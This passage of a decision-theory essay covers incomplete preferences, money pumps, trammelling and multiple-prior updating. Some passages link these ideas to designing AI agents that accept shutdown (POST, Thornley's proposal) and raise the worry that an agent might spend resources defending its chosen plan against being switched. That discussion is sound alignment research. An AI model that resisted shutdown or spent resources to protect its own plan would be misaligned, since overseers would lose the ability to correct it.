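"Independent probabilities" means the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This usually holds, but it fails if a predictor fills a box based on what it expects the agent to do after seeing the contents. In the backward-induction results, when options tie, the agent works out the rest of the problem separately for each tied option and then compares the solutions. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents because they never carry out a plan that looked worse than another at the start.

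The proof for an agent that makes a new plan at each point under certainty is short:

1. S(n₀) is not empty, by Bradley's theorem. The agent sets out on some plan p in it.
2. At a later point n, fewer plans are available, but p is still among them. Removing options cannot make p unacceptable, because it cannot create a better option or a new chain of indifferences. So p is in S(n), and the rule still permits it.
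3. Suppose the rule also permits another plan q at n. If q had not been in S(n₀), p would have excluded it, since p was acceptable at both points. So q was in S(n₀) too.
4. The agent can therefore change plans as often as it likes, and the plan it completes will be one that was acceptable at the start. No plan available at the start was better.

This gives the agent a strong form of dynamic consistency. It continues to accept its earlier plan, and any new plan it comes to accept would have been acceptable before.

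In the uncertain cases, Petersen considers only agents with a single probability distribution, although the representation theorem he uses also allows for sets of distributions. His results therefore cover preference gaps that come from unsettled values, whereas an agent with a set of priors may also reverse its plans because of new information. His later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, starts from the tension between incomplete preferences and dynamic consistency. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it characterises the most permissive preference-based rule of its kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

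### What must the agent remember and foresee?

Two agents that hold B and are offered A-minus may differ only in that one gave up A earlier and the other never had it. Petersen's rule stops the first from accepting but lets the second choose either option. An agent that keeps no record of its past options cannot apply the rule. For example, a language model that handled each offer in a fresh conversation would go back to applying maximality to each swap separately.

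A fixed habit of always taking B would protect the agent without any memory, but its choices would no longer show the gap in its preferences. If the developers want its choices to show that gap, they need to store either the original plan or a list of the options the agent has turned down.

It is harder to ensure that the agent foresees every offer. Suppose the traveller swaps A for B, expecting no more offers, and the agency then offers A-minus, which the original plan did not cover. Petersen therefore extends the rule so that the agent never picks an option if it knew that it could have had a better one earlier. The traveller remembers having had A, which is better than A-minus, and so keeps B.

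If the unexpected second offer is A-plus, a traveller who kept A learns too late that B would have led to something better. Petersen answers that the loss comes from the agent's ignorance of the offers, and that complete preferences would not have helped. An agent that was indifferent between A and B might also have kept A and had the same regret.

This seems right about who is to blame, but surprises still cause some problems for the rules. Petersen has to assume transitivity for these cases, because Suzumura consistency no longer guarantees a good result. Thornley's policy can also leave the agent with no permitted option. Suppose the agent turns down A expecting B, but finds only A-minus and A-double-minus. The policy forbids both because they are worse than A, so the agent has to break the policy and take A-minus, the better of the two. The extended rule prevents avoidable losses, but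 it sometimes makes the agent choose one option over another when it has a preferential gap between them. Petersen proves limits on this trammelling.

Philosophers disagree about whether losing through unforeseen offers shows that an agent is irrational. Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole set-up in advance, since a rational agent can lose to someone who knows more. Seamus Bradley reports an argument by Martin Peterson that taking the box without the money is irrational even if the traveller did not know on Monday that Tuesday's choice would come. Bradley gives this argument little weight because he finds it unclear when an agent without such knowledge should be coherent. Anyone who deploys an agent among strangers will probably care about these losses even if the agent is not to blame, but should count against incomplete preferences only the losses that an agent with complete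 preferences would have avoided.

### Is it arbitrary to refuse A-minus?

Once the traveller holds B, no available choice leads back to A. Critics ask why A should still affect whether the traveller may take A-minus. Adam Elga objects that on this view two agents with the same preferences and the same options must follow different requirements because their histories differ. Steele and Stefánsson add that if an agent cares about honouring its earlier commitments, its preferences should reflect that.

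One reply is to treat "A-minus after giving up A" as a different outcome from plain A-minus, so the agent can prefer B to one but not to the other. This reply is too easy, because the two outcomes differ only in their past. If any such difference could justify a preference, an agent could excuse every loss by redescribing what it got. Seamus Bradley rejects the reply for a similar reason.

A better reply is that honouring sunk costs is a mistake because it means doing something you think is worse. Someone who sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive thinks leaving would be better, but the traveller who refuses A-minus does not think keeping B is worse. Since the traveller's preferences don't settle the choice, it has to be made on some other basis, and basing it on their history doesn't lead to anything they consider worse. Flipping a coin would be just as arbitrary,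 and the traveller would lose the $50 half the time.

Gustafsson could answer that this makes the refusal harmless but not rationally required, and I doubt that the reply refutes him on that point. Hedden himself seems to accept that taking the box without the money is rational. But a designer only needs the agent to refuse reliably, whether or not rationality requires it, and following the rule never requires the agent to act against a preference.

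Some philosophers would remove the arbitrariness by letting the first choice change the agent's attitudes. Seamus Bradley attributes to Sarah Moss the view that an agent making a decision identifies with one of the complete rankings that fit its preferences, and that it avoids money pumps by using the same ranking for later choices. The traveller who gave up A for B would then prefer B to A-minus. But the first swap would close the gap in the agent's preferences, even if its designer wanted to keep it.

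## Do preferential gaps survive repeated choice?

An agent that remembers what it has given up can escape money pumps without complete preferences. But its memory and plans might narrow its choices until it acts like an agent that ranks everything, and the gaps would then be of no use to a designer. In 2019 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a kind of agent whose gaps do it no harm, but in 2023 he argued that such an agent would get rid of them.

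### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it. Suppose one member cares only about having pepperoni and another cares only about having mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. In this model, an agent that lacks a preference between two options keeps the one it has, as under Bewley's inertia assumption.

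A committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The size of the smallest such committee is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. The multi-utility theorem gives a similar set of functions for lotteries, but the members of this committee only need to rank outcomes.

Wentworth's main example of such a committee was a financial market. The distribution of wealth among traders affects what the market as a whole will buy, and the traders never agree to redistribute it. The market therefore has no single utility function, although it is very hard to exploit. Nate Soares objected that traders can sign contracts as well as swap goods, and Wentworth came to agree. Soares wrote up their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

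### Selling a veto

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops the objection with its two authors as the committee. They share a pizza and value the toppings like this:

| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni (A) to mushroom (A-minus), but they disagree about how anchovy (B) compares with either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, the committee could sometimes swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

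The terms matter. In a simplified version of the example, the two start with mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy with equal probability. They then receive one offer, which is pepperoni with probability 60% and mushroom or anchovy with probability 20% each.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/15 | 8/15 | 5/15 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
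| Both give up their vetoes | 1/15 | 11/15 | 3/15 | 2.13 | 2.53 |
| John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 1/15 | 9/15 | 5/15 | 2.27 | 2.27 |

David is worse off if they both give up their vetoes, because pepperoni offers are three times as common as anchovy offers and he ends up with too little anchovy. So they draw lots when they sign, and David gives up his veto with a probability of only 1/3. Anchovy is then exactly as likely as before. The only change is that a probability of 1/15 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which suits them both.

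If David loses the draw, the committee ranks all five toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, and cheese. If he wins, the committee still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse, but it ranks both above mushroom and below sausage. We can then give anchovy and pepperoni the same utility without contradicting any of its preferences.

The general argument has three steps:

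1. Wherever preferences contain the A, A-minus, B pattern, the members can agree to accept some swaps from A-minus to B and some from B to A. The frequency of B rises continuously with the probability of the one concession and falls with the other, so some pair of probabilities leaves it unchanged and turns some A-minus into A.
2. If the pattern never occurs, a lack of preference behaves like a tie. An agent with no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z, can have none between X and Z, since that would recreate the pattern. The options therefore fall into groups that the agent can rank and number.
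3. As long as the pattern remains somewhere, a further agreement would benefit every member. Only a committee that maximises a single utility function has no such agreement left to make.

One commenter objected that a randomised agreement still misses gains. With David's one-in-three draw, a committee that is offered anchovy and then pepperoni gets from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. The reply was that the argument requires only some agreement that beats having none, and a better one may exist.

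Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as a sketch and list several of its weak points themselves; commenters added others. It assumes:

- Foresight when signing but not when trading. The members plan for future offers, then take each offer as if it were the last. This is odd for a committee but plausible for a short-sighted system that a designer, evolution or a training process has shaped in advance.
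- Binding, cheap agreements. Once they hold anchovy, David would rather have his veto back. And under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, bargainers with private information sometimes miss deals that would benefit both.
- Shared beliefs. If John and David disagree about how common pepperoni offers are, there may be no probabilities that attract both, although they could also bet on the disagreement.
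- Trades that can happen. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, or the step to anchovy is irreversible in the way death is, giving up the vetoes gains nothing.
- Stable values. If vegetarians often swap sausage for mushroom, then mushroom is worth having for a while and loses that value as time runs out. The agreement would have to be a policy that changes over time.
- Independence. Ranking the toppings does not yet give an expected utility over lotteries. A committee might choose a fair draw between two toppings over either one for certain, which independence rules out. A commenter suspected that the commitments that restore completeness may break independence, and nobody in the discussion settled the point.

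### Would an agent that looks ahead need the agreement?

Thornley answered in the comments that the argument works only against agents that choose by a short-sighted veto. His alternative, the Caprice Rule, forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on one. An agent that holds mushroom and knows that anchovy and then pepperoni are coming must accept anchovy, because keeping mushroom is worse than ending up with pepperoni. The agent gets the benefit without any agreement, and can still choose freely between stopping at anchovy and going on to pepperoni.

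Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, so Thornley extended the rule to cover uncertain offers. If an agent that takes anchovy has a 50% chance of then being offered pepperoni, and would accept with probability p, taking anchovy amounts to a lottery that gives pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare that lottery with mushroom and never has to choose a dominated lottery. If it doesn't know that a better trade was possible, it won't notice the loss, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

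The remaining case is one where something with foresight shapes an agent that lacks it. Thornley concedes that training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network step by step to improve its score, might be such a case, but he argues that even then, filling a preferential gap doesn't always help. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, an agent that picks A misses a later chance to get A-plus, and in the other, an agent that picks B misses a later chance to get B-plus. If the agent picks A with probability p, it misses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is.

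The example depends on the agent choosing afresh. A veto committee that starts with A in one situation and B in the other refuses to move in both, so it always misses out. If its members agreed to rank A-plus above B and B above A, they would miss out only half the time. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore seems right about agents that stick with what they have and can't plan ahead, but it doesn't show that a far-sighted agent must complete its preferences.

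### When choices narrow

Even a far-sighted agent might fill its preferential gaps without meaning to. One commenter asked whether the Caprice Rule completes the agent's preferences one decision at a time. Thornley agreed that the rule moves them toward completeness, but said they would become complete only after the agent had faced a very wide range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

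Trammelling is the narrowing of an agent's choices over time until it acts as if its preferential gaps had been filled. Petersen studied how much trammelling occurs under Dynamic Strong Maximality, his rule that breaks some ties based on what was acceptable at the start.

| What the agent faces | Trammelling? |
|---|---|
| Choices it foresees, including those it can only assign probabilities to | No |
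| Unforeseen choices among outcomes it already knew were available | No |
| Unforeseen choices that bring new outcomes | Sometimes, within limits |

For foreseen choices, Petersen gives a conceptual argument, based on his consistency theorems, that the agent can still reach every outcome it could acceptably have aimed for at the start. For unforeseen choices, he gives formal proofs, but they cover only decision trees without chance events.

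Trammelling occurs when the traveller, having given up A for the safari (B), must refuse an unexpected offer of A-minus despite the preferential gap between B and A-minus. Petersen proves two limits on this, assuming transitive preferences. First, the agent can choose freely among the available options if it ranks none of them against each other and prefers nothing else it could conceivably get to any of them. Second, if the options divide into classes, so that the agent can compare any two within a class but none across classes, it can always choose freely between the best options of different classes. The traveller may therefore pick either the best possible scuba holiday or the best possible safari when both are on offer, however many unexpected offers came before.

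The condition about classes is strict. The pizza committee fails it because it can compare mushroom with sausage and sausage with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy. More generally, when an agent can't compare two options, it can usually compare each of them with a third that is better than both on every count, and this also violates the condition. The condition does fit POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), a proposal for shutdown under which an agent compares two possible futures only if they last equally long.

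### One tree, two descriptions

In the discussion under Petersen's essay, Wentworth objected that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He said that only the agent's behavior matters for safety, so it makes no difference that other plans were once permissible. Petersen answered that an agent that picks B today might pick A if it faced the same choice again. The permissible plans are those the agent doesn't mind exchanging for one another.

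Wentworth and Petersen describe the same behaviour and would predict the same moves when the traveller is offered B for A and then A-minus for B. Suppose the traveller tosses a coin at the first offer, and we run the tree a hundred times from the beginning. About fifty runs end with A, about fifty with B and none with A-minus. Wentworth can say that in any run that reached B, the traveller then acts like someone who prefers B to A-minus, while Petersen can say that across the whole set of runs, A and B were both open throughout.

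A traveller with a preferential gap can differ from one who clearly prefers the safari in what they would pay to keep it. Suppose the agency tells a traveller who has reached B, the safari, that it will switch the booking back to A unless it receives $5. Someone who clearly preferred the safari would pay. A traveller with a gap between A and the safari less $5 has no preference for paying, and having chosen B earlier doesn't change that. To predict whether a traveller would pay, we therefore need to know the range of options they find permissible, rather than the plan they happened to follow.

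But the range is also inconclusive, because a preferential gap can remain when one option is made slightly worse. An indifferent traveller would never pay the $5, but maximality permits a traveller with a gap to pay it or not, and one who decided by tossing a coin would pay half the time. Wentworth's worry that an agent might pick a plan and then spend resources defending it is therefore reasonable. Petersen agreed that permissibility alone is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and that Thornley's proposal needs its further requirements.

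The two of them came closer to agreement when Wentworth restated the aim in terms of how the agent spends resources. The agent should spend nothing on crossing the preferential gap in either direction, but should still spend resources to improve its outcome on whichever side it is on. He noted that no standard expected utility maximiser can do this across enough pairs of options.

An agent may also trade across a preferential gap to get something it prefers to what it has. Another commenter considered an agent that holds A and knows it can swap A for B and then B for A-plus. Petersen's rule excludes keeping A, so the agent always accepts B at the first step, although it has no preference between A and B. If A-plus is worth $50 more than A, the agent would even pay a $5 fee to get B. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either B or A-plus. That is true, but a designer could not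 rely on the gap to keep the agent from trading for B.

### Could a complete agent stand in?

Some people go further and claim that a complete agent can always replace an incomplete one and will usually be simpler. They argue that if a utility function can explain whatever the incomplete agent did, we might as well build the agent with that function.

In a single known tree they have a point. An agent with equal utilities for A and B and a lower one for A-minus could produce all hundred of the traveller's runs. The match fails once the menu changes, as in an example of Petersen's:

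| Menu | What the traveller may choose | What a matching utility function needs |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus, A, B | A-plus or B | u(A-plus) = u(B) |
| A-plus, B, B-plus | A-plus or B-plus | u(A-plus) = u(B-plus) |

The two equations imply that B and B-plus are equally good, but the traveller prefers B-plus. So no single function fits both menus, although a different function could fit each.

The mismatch can even arise within one tree if the agent collects several things. Suppose the traveller chooses one holiday from A and B-plus, then another from A-plus and B, and takes both trips. The traveller may end up with any pair except A and B, which is worse than B-plus and A-plus together. A function that adds up the values of the two trips would have to score the three permitted pairs equally, which requires u(A) = u(B-plus) and u(A-plus) = u(B). But A-plus is better than A, and B-plus is better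 than B, so A-plus would have to score higher than itself. A function that scored each pair as a whole could fit this tree, but it would be little help in predicting what the traveller does in the next one.

A weaker version of the claim is true. If an agent's gaps can be filled consistently, some complete agent makes only choices that the incomplete agent could also have made. For example, the complete agent might rank every safari above every scuba holiday and otherwise agree with the traveller. Someone who only wants good holidays loses nothing by using the complete agent instead. But it would pay the $5 to keep its safari every time, and would often pay much more, so it doesn't suit a designer who wants an agent that won't pay to move across the gap.

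It is also easy to create an agent with complete preferences by accident. A commenter under *Why Not Subagents?* observed that an incomplete agent lacks only a rule for breaking ties, which its makers could add or the agent could adopt for itself. Thornley granted that this remains a problem. Filling its preferential gaps would never lead the agent to do anything it now disprefers, so it has no reason of its own to keep them.

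## What happens to multiple-prior rules when the agent learns?

The traveller learned nothing about the world between offers. Most agents do learn between choices, and an agent with a set of priors has to revise all of them.

The usual way to update a set of priors is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. After the agent learns that an event E has happened, the updated version of each prior π assigns any event F the probability π(F and E)/π(E), and the updated priors form the new set. An expected utility maximiser with a single prior that updates by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent, meaning that it later still wants to carry out the plan it chose earlier. An agent that uses maxmin expected utility, which scores each act by its lowest expected utility across the priors in the set, may instead want to abandon its earlier plan.

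### A reversal in Ellsberg's urn

Suppose again that an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and that a winning bet pays $100. The agent can plan to bet on black-or-yellow or on red-or-yellow, but it learns whether the ball drawn is yellow before it has to choose between black and red. The probability of black, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

1. Before any news, maxmin ranks black-or-yellow (worst case 2/3) above red-or-yellow (worst case 1/3).
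2. The agent hears that the ball is not yellow. The probability of red is now (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The probability of black is b/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 0 to 2/3.
3. The worst case is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

The original plan looked safe because any shortage of black balls meant more yellow ones, and yellow also won. The news removes that protection.

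*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows how such a reversal can cost the agent money. Suppose the agent can either have the bet on red-or-yellow for free or pay $1 for a bet that wins on yellow and lets it choose between red and black once it hears that the ball is not yellow. It pays because it plans to choose black, which would raise its worst case from $33.33 to $65.67. But if the ball is not yellow, it chooses red. It has then paid $1 for a bet it could have had for free, so it is worse off whatever the colour of the ball. Unless it looks ahead to its later choice, this agent strictly prefers each step that leads to the loss, whereas the traveller's preferences only permitted one.

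A different updating rule would not solve the problem in general. Ellsberg's subjects preferred betting on red to betting on black, and betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, both choices become a choice between red and black. If they now prefer red, they reverse the second preference, and if they prefer black, they reverse the first. They can keep both preferences only if their choice depends on what yellow would have paid.

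Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, describes the resulting trade-off. A theory can have any two of the following, but not all three in full:

- complete freedom in how the agent treats unknown probabilities;
- dynamic consistency;
- consequentialism, which means that the agent's preferences at any point depend only on what can still happen.

### Prior sets that prevent reversals

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep dynamic consistency and consequentialism by requiring the set of priors to have a property they call rectangularity. A set is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for the next observation with other priors' beliefs after each possible observation always gives a prior that is already in the set.

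The urn's prior set fails this test. Under one of its priors, there are no yellow balls, and under another, there are no black ones. If we take the probability of yellow from the first (0) and the probability of red given "not yellow" from the second (1), we get a distribution in which the ball is certainly red. That distribution isn't in the set, because the agent knows that only a third of the balls are red.

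Epstein and Schneider proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the maxmin axioms at every point, they are dynamically consistent if and only if the prior set is rectangular and the agent updates it prior by prior. The agent can then work backwards, finding the worst-case value of its position after each possible observation and then taking the worst case over the probabilities of those observations. This gives the same answer as taking the worst case over whole priors, because a rectangular set contains the prior formed by combining the worst distributions from each step.

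We have to add the missing combinations to make the urn agent consistent, and this changes the worst-case chances of winning before any news arrives. The theorem requires every prior to give each possible observation a positive probability, so Epstein and Schneider's own example uses a narrower range for the unknown colour, from 1/6 to 1/2.

| Range for black | Bet | Original prior set | Smallest rectangular set |
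|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 to 2/3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | Red or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In both cases the agent now prefers red-or-yellow from the start. It avoids the reversal only by giving up the ranking that the prior set was meant to explain. It also acts as if it didn't know how many red balls there are.

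Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this example, but they think it is natural when the agent's uncertainty concerns one step at a time. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by 1 in each period, and the agent knows only that the probability of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer can specify such a range for every step and every history, and exactly one rectangular set matches all these ranges. (Robust Markov decision processes, which some learning algorithms use, also work with sets of transition probabilities.) If the designer instead starts with every distribution within some distance of a reference model, they will usually have to enlarge the set to make it rectangular. Epstein and Schneider therefore distinguish the probability laws that the agent considers possible from the larger set it uses to make consistent choices.

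Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. The urn's original set is rectangular if the agent first learns whether the ball is red, since the probability of red is 1/3 under every prior. So the designer has to know what the agent will observe, and when, before choosing the set. This requirement is reasonable for a controller that reads the same sensors every second, but much harder to meet for an agent that decides which documents to open.

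In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) describe the enlargement as adding experts to a panel until its opinions form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original opinions. They recommend it for combining opinions without guaranteed regret. The added experts may hold views that none of the original experts would accept, as in the urn example.

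Other rules for unknown probabilities face restrictions too. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) studies agents that evaluate consumption over time by working backwards. If their preferences satisfy the standard dynamic version of monotonicity, these agents must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which roughly means that adding the same amount of utility in every state cannot make them more or less cautious about unknown probabilities.

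### When evidence widens the range

Prior-by-prior updating can increase an agent's uncertainty, although one would expect information to reduce it. Evidence dilates the range of probabilities for an event if the range becomes wider whatever the agent learns.

*Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Beissner and Zierhut, 2022) gives a four-state example that we can describe with a coin and a lamp. The coin is fair. After the toss, the lamp shows green or red, but the agent has no idea how its colour depends on the coin. Let h be the probability of green after heads, and t the probability of green after tails. Each could be anything from 0 to 1.

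If the lamp shows green, the probability of heads is h/(h + t). This is 1 if the lamp shows green only after heads, and 0 if it shows green only after tails. The probability of heads was exactly 1/2, and now it could be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the lamp shows red.

Suppose the agent can choose between a ticket that pays $100 on heads and a sure $40. Before the agent sees the lamp, the ticket is worth $50 under every prior, so a maxmin agent takes the ticket. After it sees either colour, the ticket's worst case is $0, so it takes the $40. An agent that foresees this switch would pay up to $10 not to look at the lamp. In the urn, a maxmin agent that expects to switch from black to red would pay up to a third of the $100 prize not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

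Beissner and Zierhut regard dilation as a kind of forgetting, because the agent knew the probability of heads and then loses that knowledge. The wider range isn't absurd in itself, because a green lamp might be strong evidence for heads or for tails, and the agent doesn't know which. But the agent knew before looking that it would end up in this position, so it seems odd that looking should change the value of the ticket.

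### Do Bewley preferences fare better?

Prior-by-prior updating suits Bewley preferences, which require unanimity among the priors, much better than it suits maxmin. Take two plans f and g that pay the same unless E happens. For each prior π, the difference in expected utility before the news is

E_π(f) − E_π(g) = π(E) × (the same difference after learning E).

Since π(E) is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so f is better under every prior before the news if and only if it is better under every updated prior afterwards. In the urn example, the agent has a gap between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow at the start, and a gap between black and red after learning that the ball is not yellow. Maxmin loses this consistency because it may use different priors to evaluate the two bets. After the news, the worst case for red is the prior with no yellow balls, and the worst case for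 black is the prior with no black balls.

Beissner and Zierhut combine two earlier results to show that prior-by-prior updating is the only rule consistent with Bayes' law that keeps Bewley preferences dynamically consistent whatever information arrives. Their result doesn't require rectangularity.

A Bewley agent can therefore also always keep to a plan that was undominated at the start without acting against its current preferences. If another continuation became better under every updated prior, the agent could have included it in its original plan and improved the whole plan under every original prior. A maxmin agent may have to act against its current preferences to keep to its plan.

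The agent may still drift if it chooses freely whenever it has a gap. In the lamp example, it prefers the ticket to $40 before it looks. After it sees either colour, it has a gap between them, so maximality permits it to take the $40. If it does so whichever colour it sees, it has followed a dominated plan, because it gets $40 for certain when keeping the ticket would have been worth $50 under every prior. This resembles the money pumps that exploit gaps between outcomes, and the same remedies should work. The agent can remember its plan, or apply inertia with the ticket as its status quo.

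Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update a prior on an event to which it gave zero probability. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) addresses this problem in a separate model that also allows incomplete preferences. For example, a car maker might be virtually certain that neither battery nor fuel-cell cars will work, yet still need beliefs about fuel cells in case batteries turn out to be viable. In one version of the example, the firm can't rank a bet on batteries against a bet on fuel cells, no matter how much either prize is increased.

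### What other updating rules do in markets

The main alternative Beissner and Zierhut consider is maximum-likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the priors under which the news was most probable, then updates those. In the lamp example, it keeps the prior under which green was certain after both heads and tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under their assumptions, this is the only rule consistent with Bayes' law that prevents the kind of spreading uncertainty they object to.

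In the urn, this rule keeps only the prior with no yellow balls, which makes black twice as likely as red. A maxmin agent would then carry out its plan to bet on black-or-yellow. If yellow had paid nothing, however, the agent would have planned to bet on red, and the rule would have made it switch to black. The rule would also make a Bewley agent prefer black, although that agent could not rank the two bets before the news.

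Beissner and Zierhut trace the consequences in a market with four possible states and two traders who have the same tastes and endowments. One trader knows that states 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4, but doesn't know how the remaining half is divided between states 1 and 4. The other assigns probability 1/4 to every state. They trade, learn whether the true state is 1 or 2 rather than 3 or 4, and can then trade again.

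Suppose they learn that it is state 1 or state 2:

- Under maximum-likelihood updating, the first trader now gives state 1 probability 2/3 and state 2 probability 1/3. This trader wants more consumption in state 1 and less in state 2, which moves prices. The other trader then changes plans too, despite having precise and consistent beliefs.
- Under prior-by-prior updating, the first trader's preferences remain consistent, but the probability of state 2 could now be anything from 1/3 to 1. Many different prices can clear the market, and at some of them the traders move away from their original plans.

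Either way, the market can end up with a Pareto inefficient allocation, meaning that another feasible allocation would have been better for both traders by their original preferences. Inertia prevents the inefficient trade in the second case, because the first trader doesn't prefer the new plan to the old one, but not in the first case, where the trader does.

No updating rule consistent with Bayes' law can guarantee both that the agent is dynamically consistent and that updating avoids spreading uncertainty for every prior set. If the set is rectangular, the two properties no longer conflict, because the rule that guarantees one gives the same posteriors as the rule that guarantees the other. Beissner and Zierhut also prove that if every trader's updating is dynamically consistent, all market equilibria with inertia are efficient. They can drop the inertia requirement only under a much stronger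 condition than rectangularity.

People don't all seem to update by the same rule. Beissner and Zierhut cite two experiments in which about 55% of subjects behaved as if they updated prior by prior and about a third as if they used maximum likelihood. In another experiment, about 68% of subjects made dynamically inconsistent choices in a version of the urn.

### Comparing the remedies

Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss another proposal, by Hanany and Klibanoff, in which the agent changes its beliefs to fit its plan. If it planned to bet on black-or-yellow, it drops every prior that gives black a probability below 1/6 (fewer than 15 black balls). After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, red and black both have a worst-case probability of 1/3, so it can still bet on black.

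| Remedy | What a maxmin agent does in the urn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular set | Prefers red-or-yellow from the start | Acts as if the share of red balls were unknown |
| Planning ahead for its later choices | Expects to switch to red, so avoids the news | May pay to avoid free information |
| Commitment to a plan | Bets on black, although it now prefers red | Needs something that holds it to the plan |
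| Updating to fit the plan | Drops some priors, then bets on black | Its beliefs depend on its plan as well as the evidence |

Planning ahead, which Siniscalchi favours, means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually carry out. It protects the agent from paying $1 for nothing, because the agent foresees the switch and takes the free bet. The agent must predict its later choices accurately, but it doesn't need to remember the original plan. For a trained system, commitment may be easier, since a designer can store a plan outside the system and have other software enforce it. But the agent must still respond to news that gives it a good reason to change course, and few real plans cover every possible observation.

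### Is this a reason to reject multiple priors?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it would not regret it once the decision was explained to them. Ellsberg's choices look sensible in isolation, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that they fail this test because anyone who saw their consequences would find them embarrassing.

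Besides the dominated choice and the payment to avoid information, their main example concerns sunk costs. With the prizes scaled up to $100, the agent may first pay S dollars so that a yellow ball pays $100 instead of nothing. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on red or black. The agent uses maxmin and keeps to the plan it chose at the start.

| Cost S | Value of paying, then betting on black | Value of not paying, then betting on red | Plan |
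|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $36.67 | $33.33 | Pay, then bet on black |
| $40 | $26.67 | $33.33 | Don't pay, then bet on red |

Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the payment can no longer affect which colour wins. Yet the agent bets on black if it paid and on red if it didn't. If it does this by changing its beliefs, as Hanany and Klibanoff propose, then the beliefs it forms from the same evidence depend on whether it paid.

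Al-Najjar and Weinstein give a simpler explanation of Ellsberg's results. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have influenced the odds, so it is sensible to be wary when the odds are unknown. Subjects carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. On this view, aversion to unknown probabilities is a useful heuristic misapplied, and a theory of rational choice need not accommodate it.

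Siniscalchi agrees that an agent that fails to foresee its own reversals isn't rational, but he denies that paying to avoid the news shows a dislike of information. An agent that hears the news also loses the ability to commit to betting on black, so avoiding the news means both forgoing information and keeping that commitment. To separate the two, he changes the example. Without information, the agent can bet on red-or-yellow or on black alone. With information, it can choose its bet separately after "yellow" and "not yellow".

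- If it can commit itself in advance, it plans to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black otherwise. Its worst-case chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so the information is valuable.
- If it cannot commit itself, it will bet on red after "not yellow". Its worst case is then 1/3, the same as without information.

More generally, information cannot hurt an agent that can commit to any plan, because it can always commit to ignoring what it learns.

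Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes has an urge that reasoning won't remove, whereas an agent can change its decision model if it doesn't like the results. Siniscalchi replies that we should only consider preferences that the agent has already had time to reconsider. If it still holds them, he says, the critics are merely expressing their own preference for dynamic consistency. He is more sympathetic to their objection to beliefs that depend on plans, although he finds nothing logically inconsistent in such beliefs.

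Siniscalchi's distinction between information and commitment seems right, and a designer can use it to see that a maxmin agent lacks commitment. But his appeal to settled preferences is less persuasive for an artificial agent, because its designer can choose another decision rule. If the designer chooses maxmin, someone has to provide the commitment or accept that the agent will sometimes avoid useful evidence, such as the result of a diagnostic test. An agent that avoids such tests is a poor choice for work that depends on them.

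Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude Bewley's incomplete preferences and minimax regret from their critique. A Bewley agent that updates each prior separately and remembers its plan avoids the reversal in the urn example without changing its prior set or distorting its beliefs. But the designer has to specify a starting plan, because the preferences alone will often permit many.

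## Can learning algorithms be built on multiple priors?

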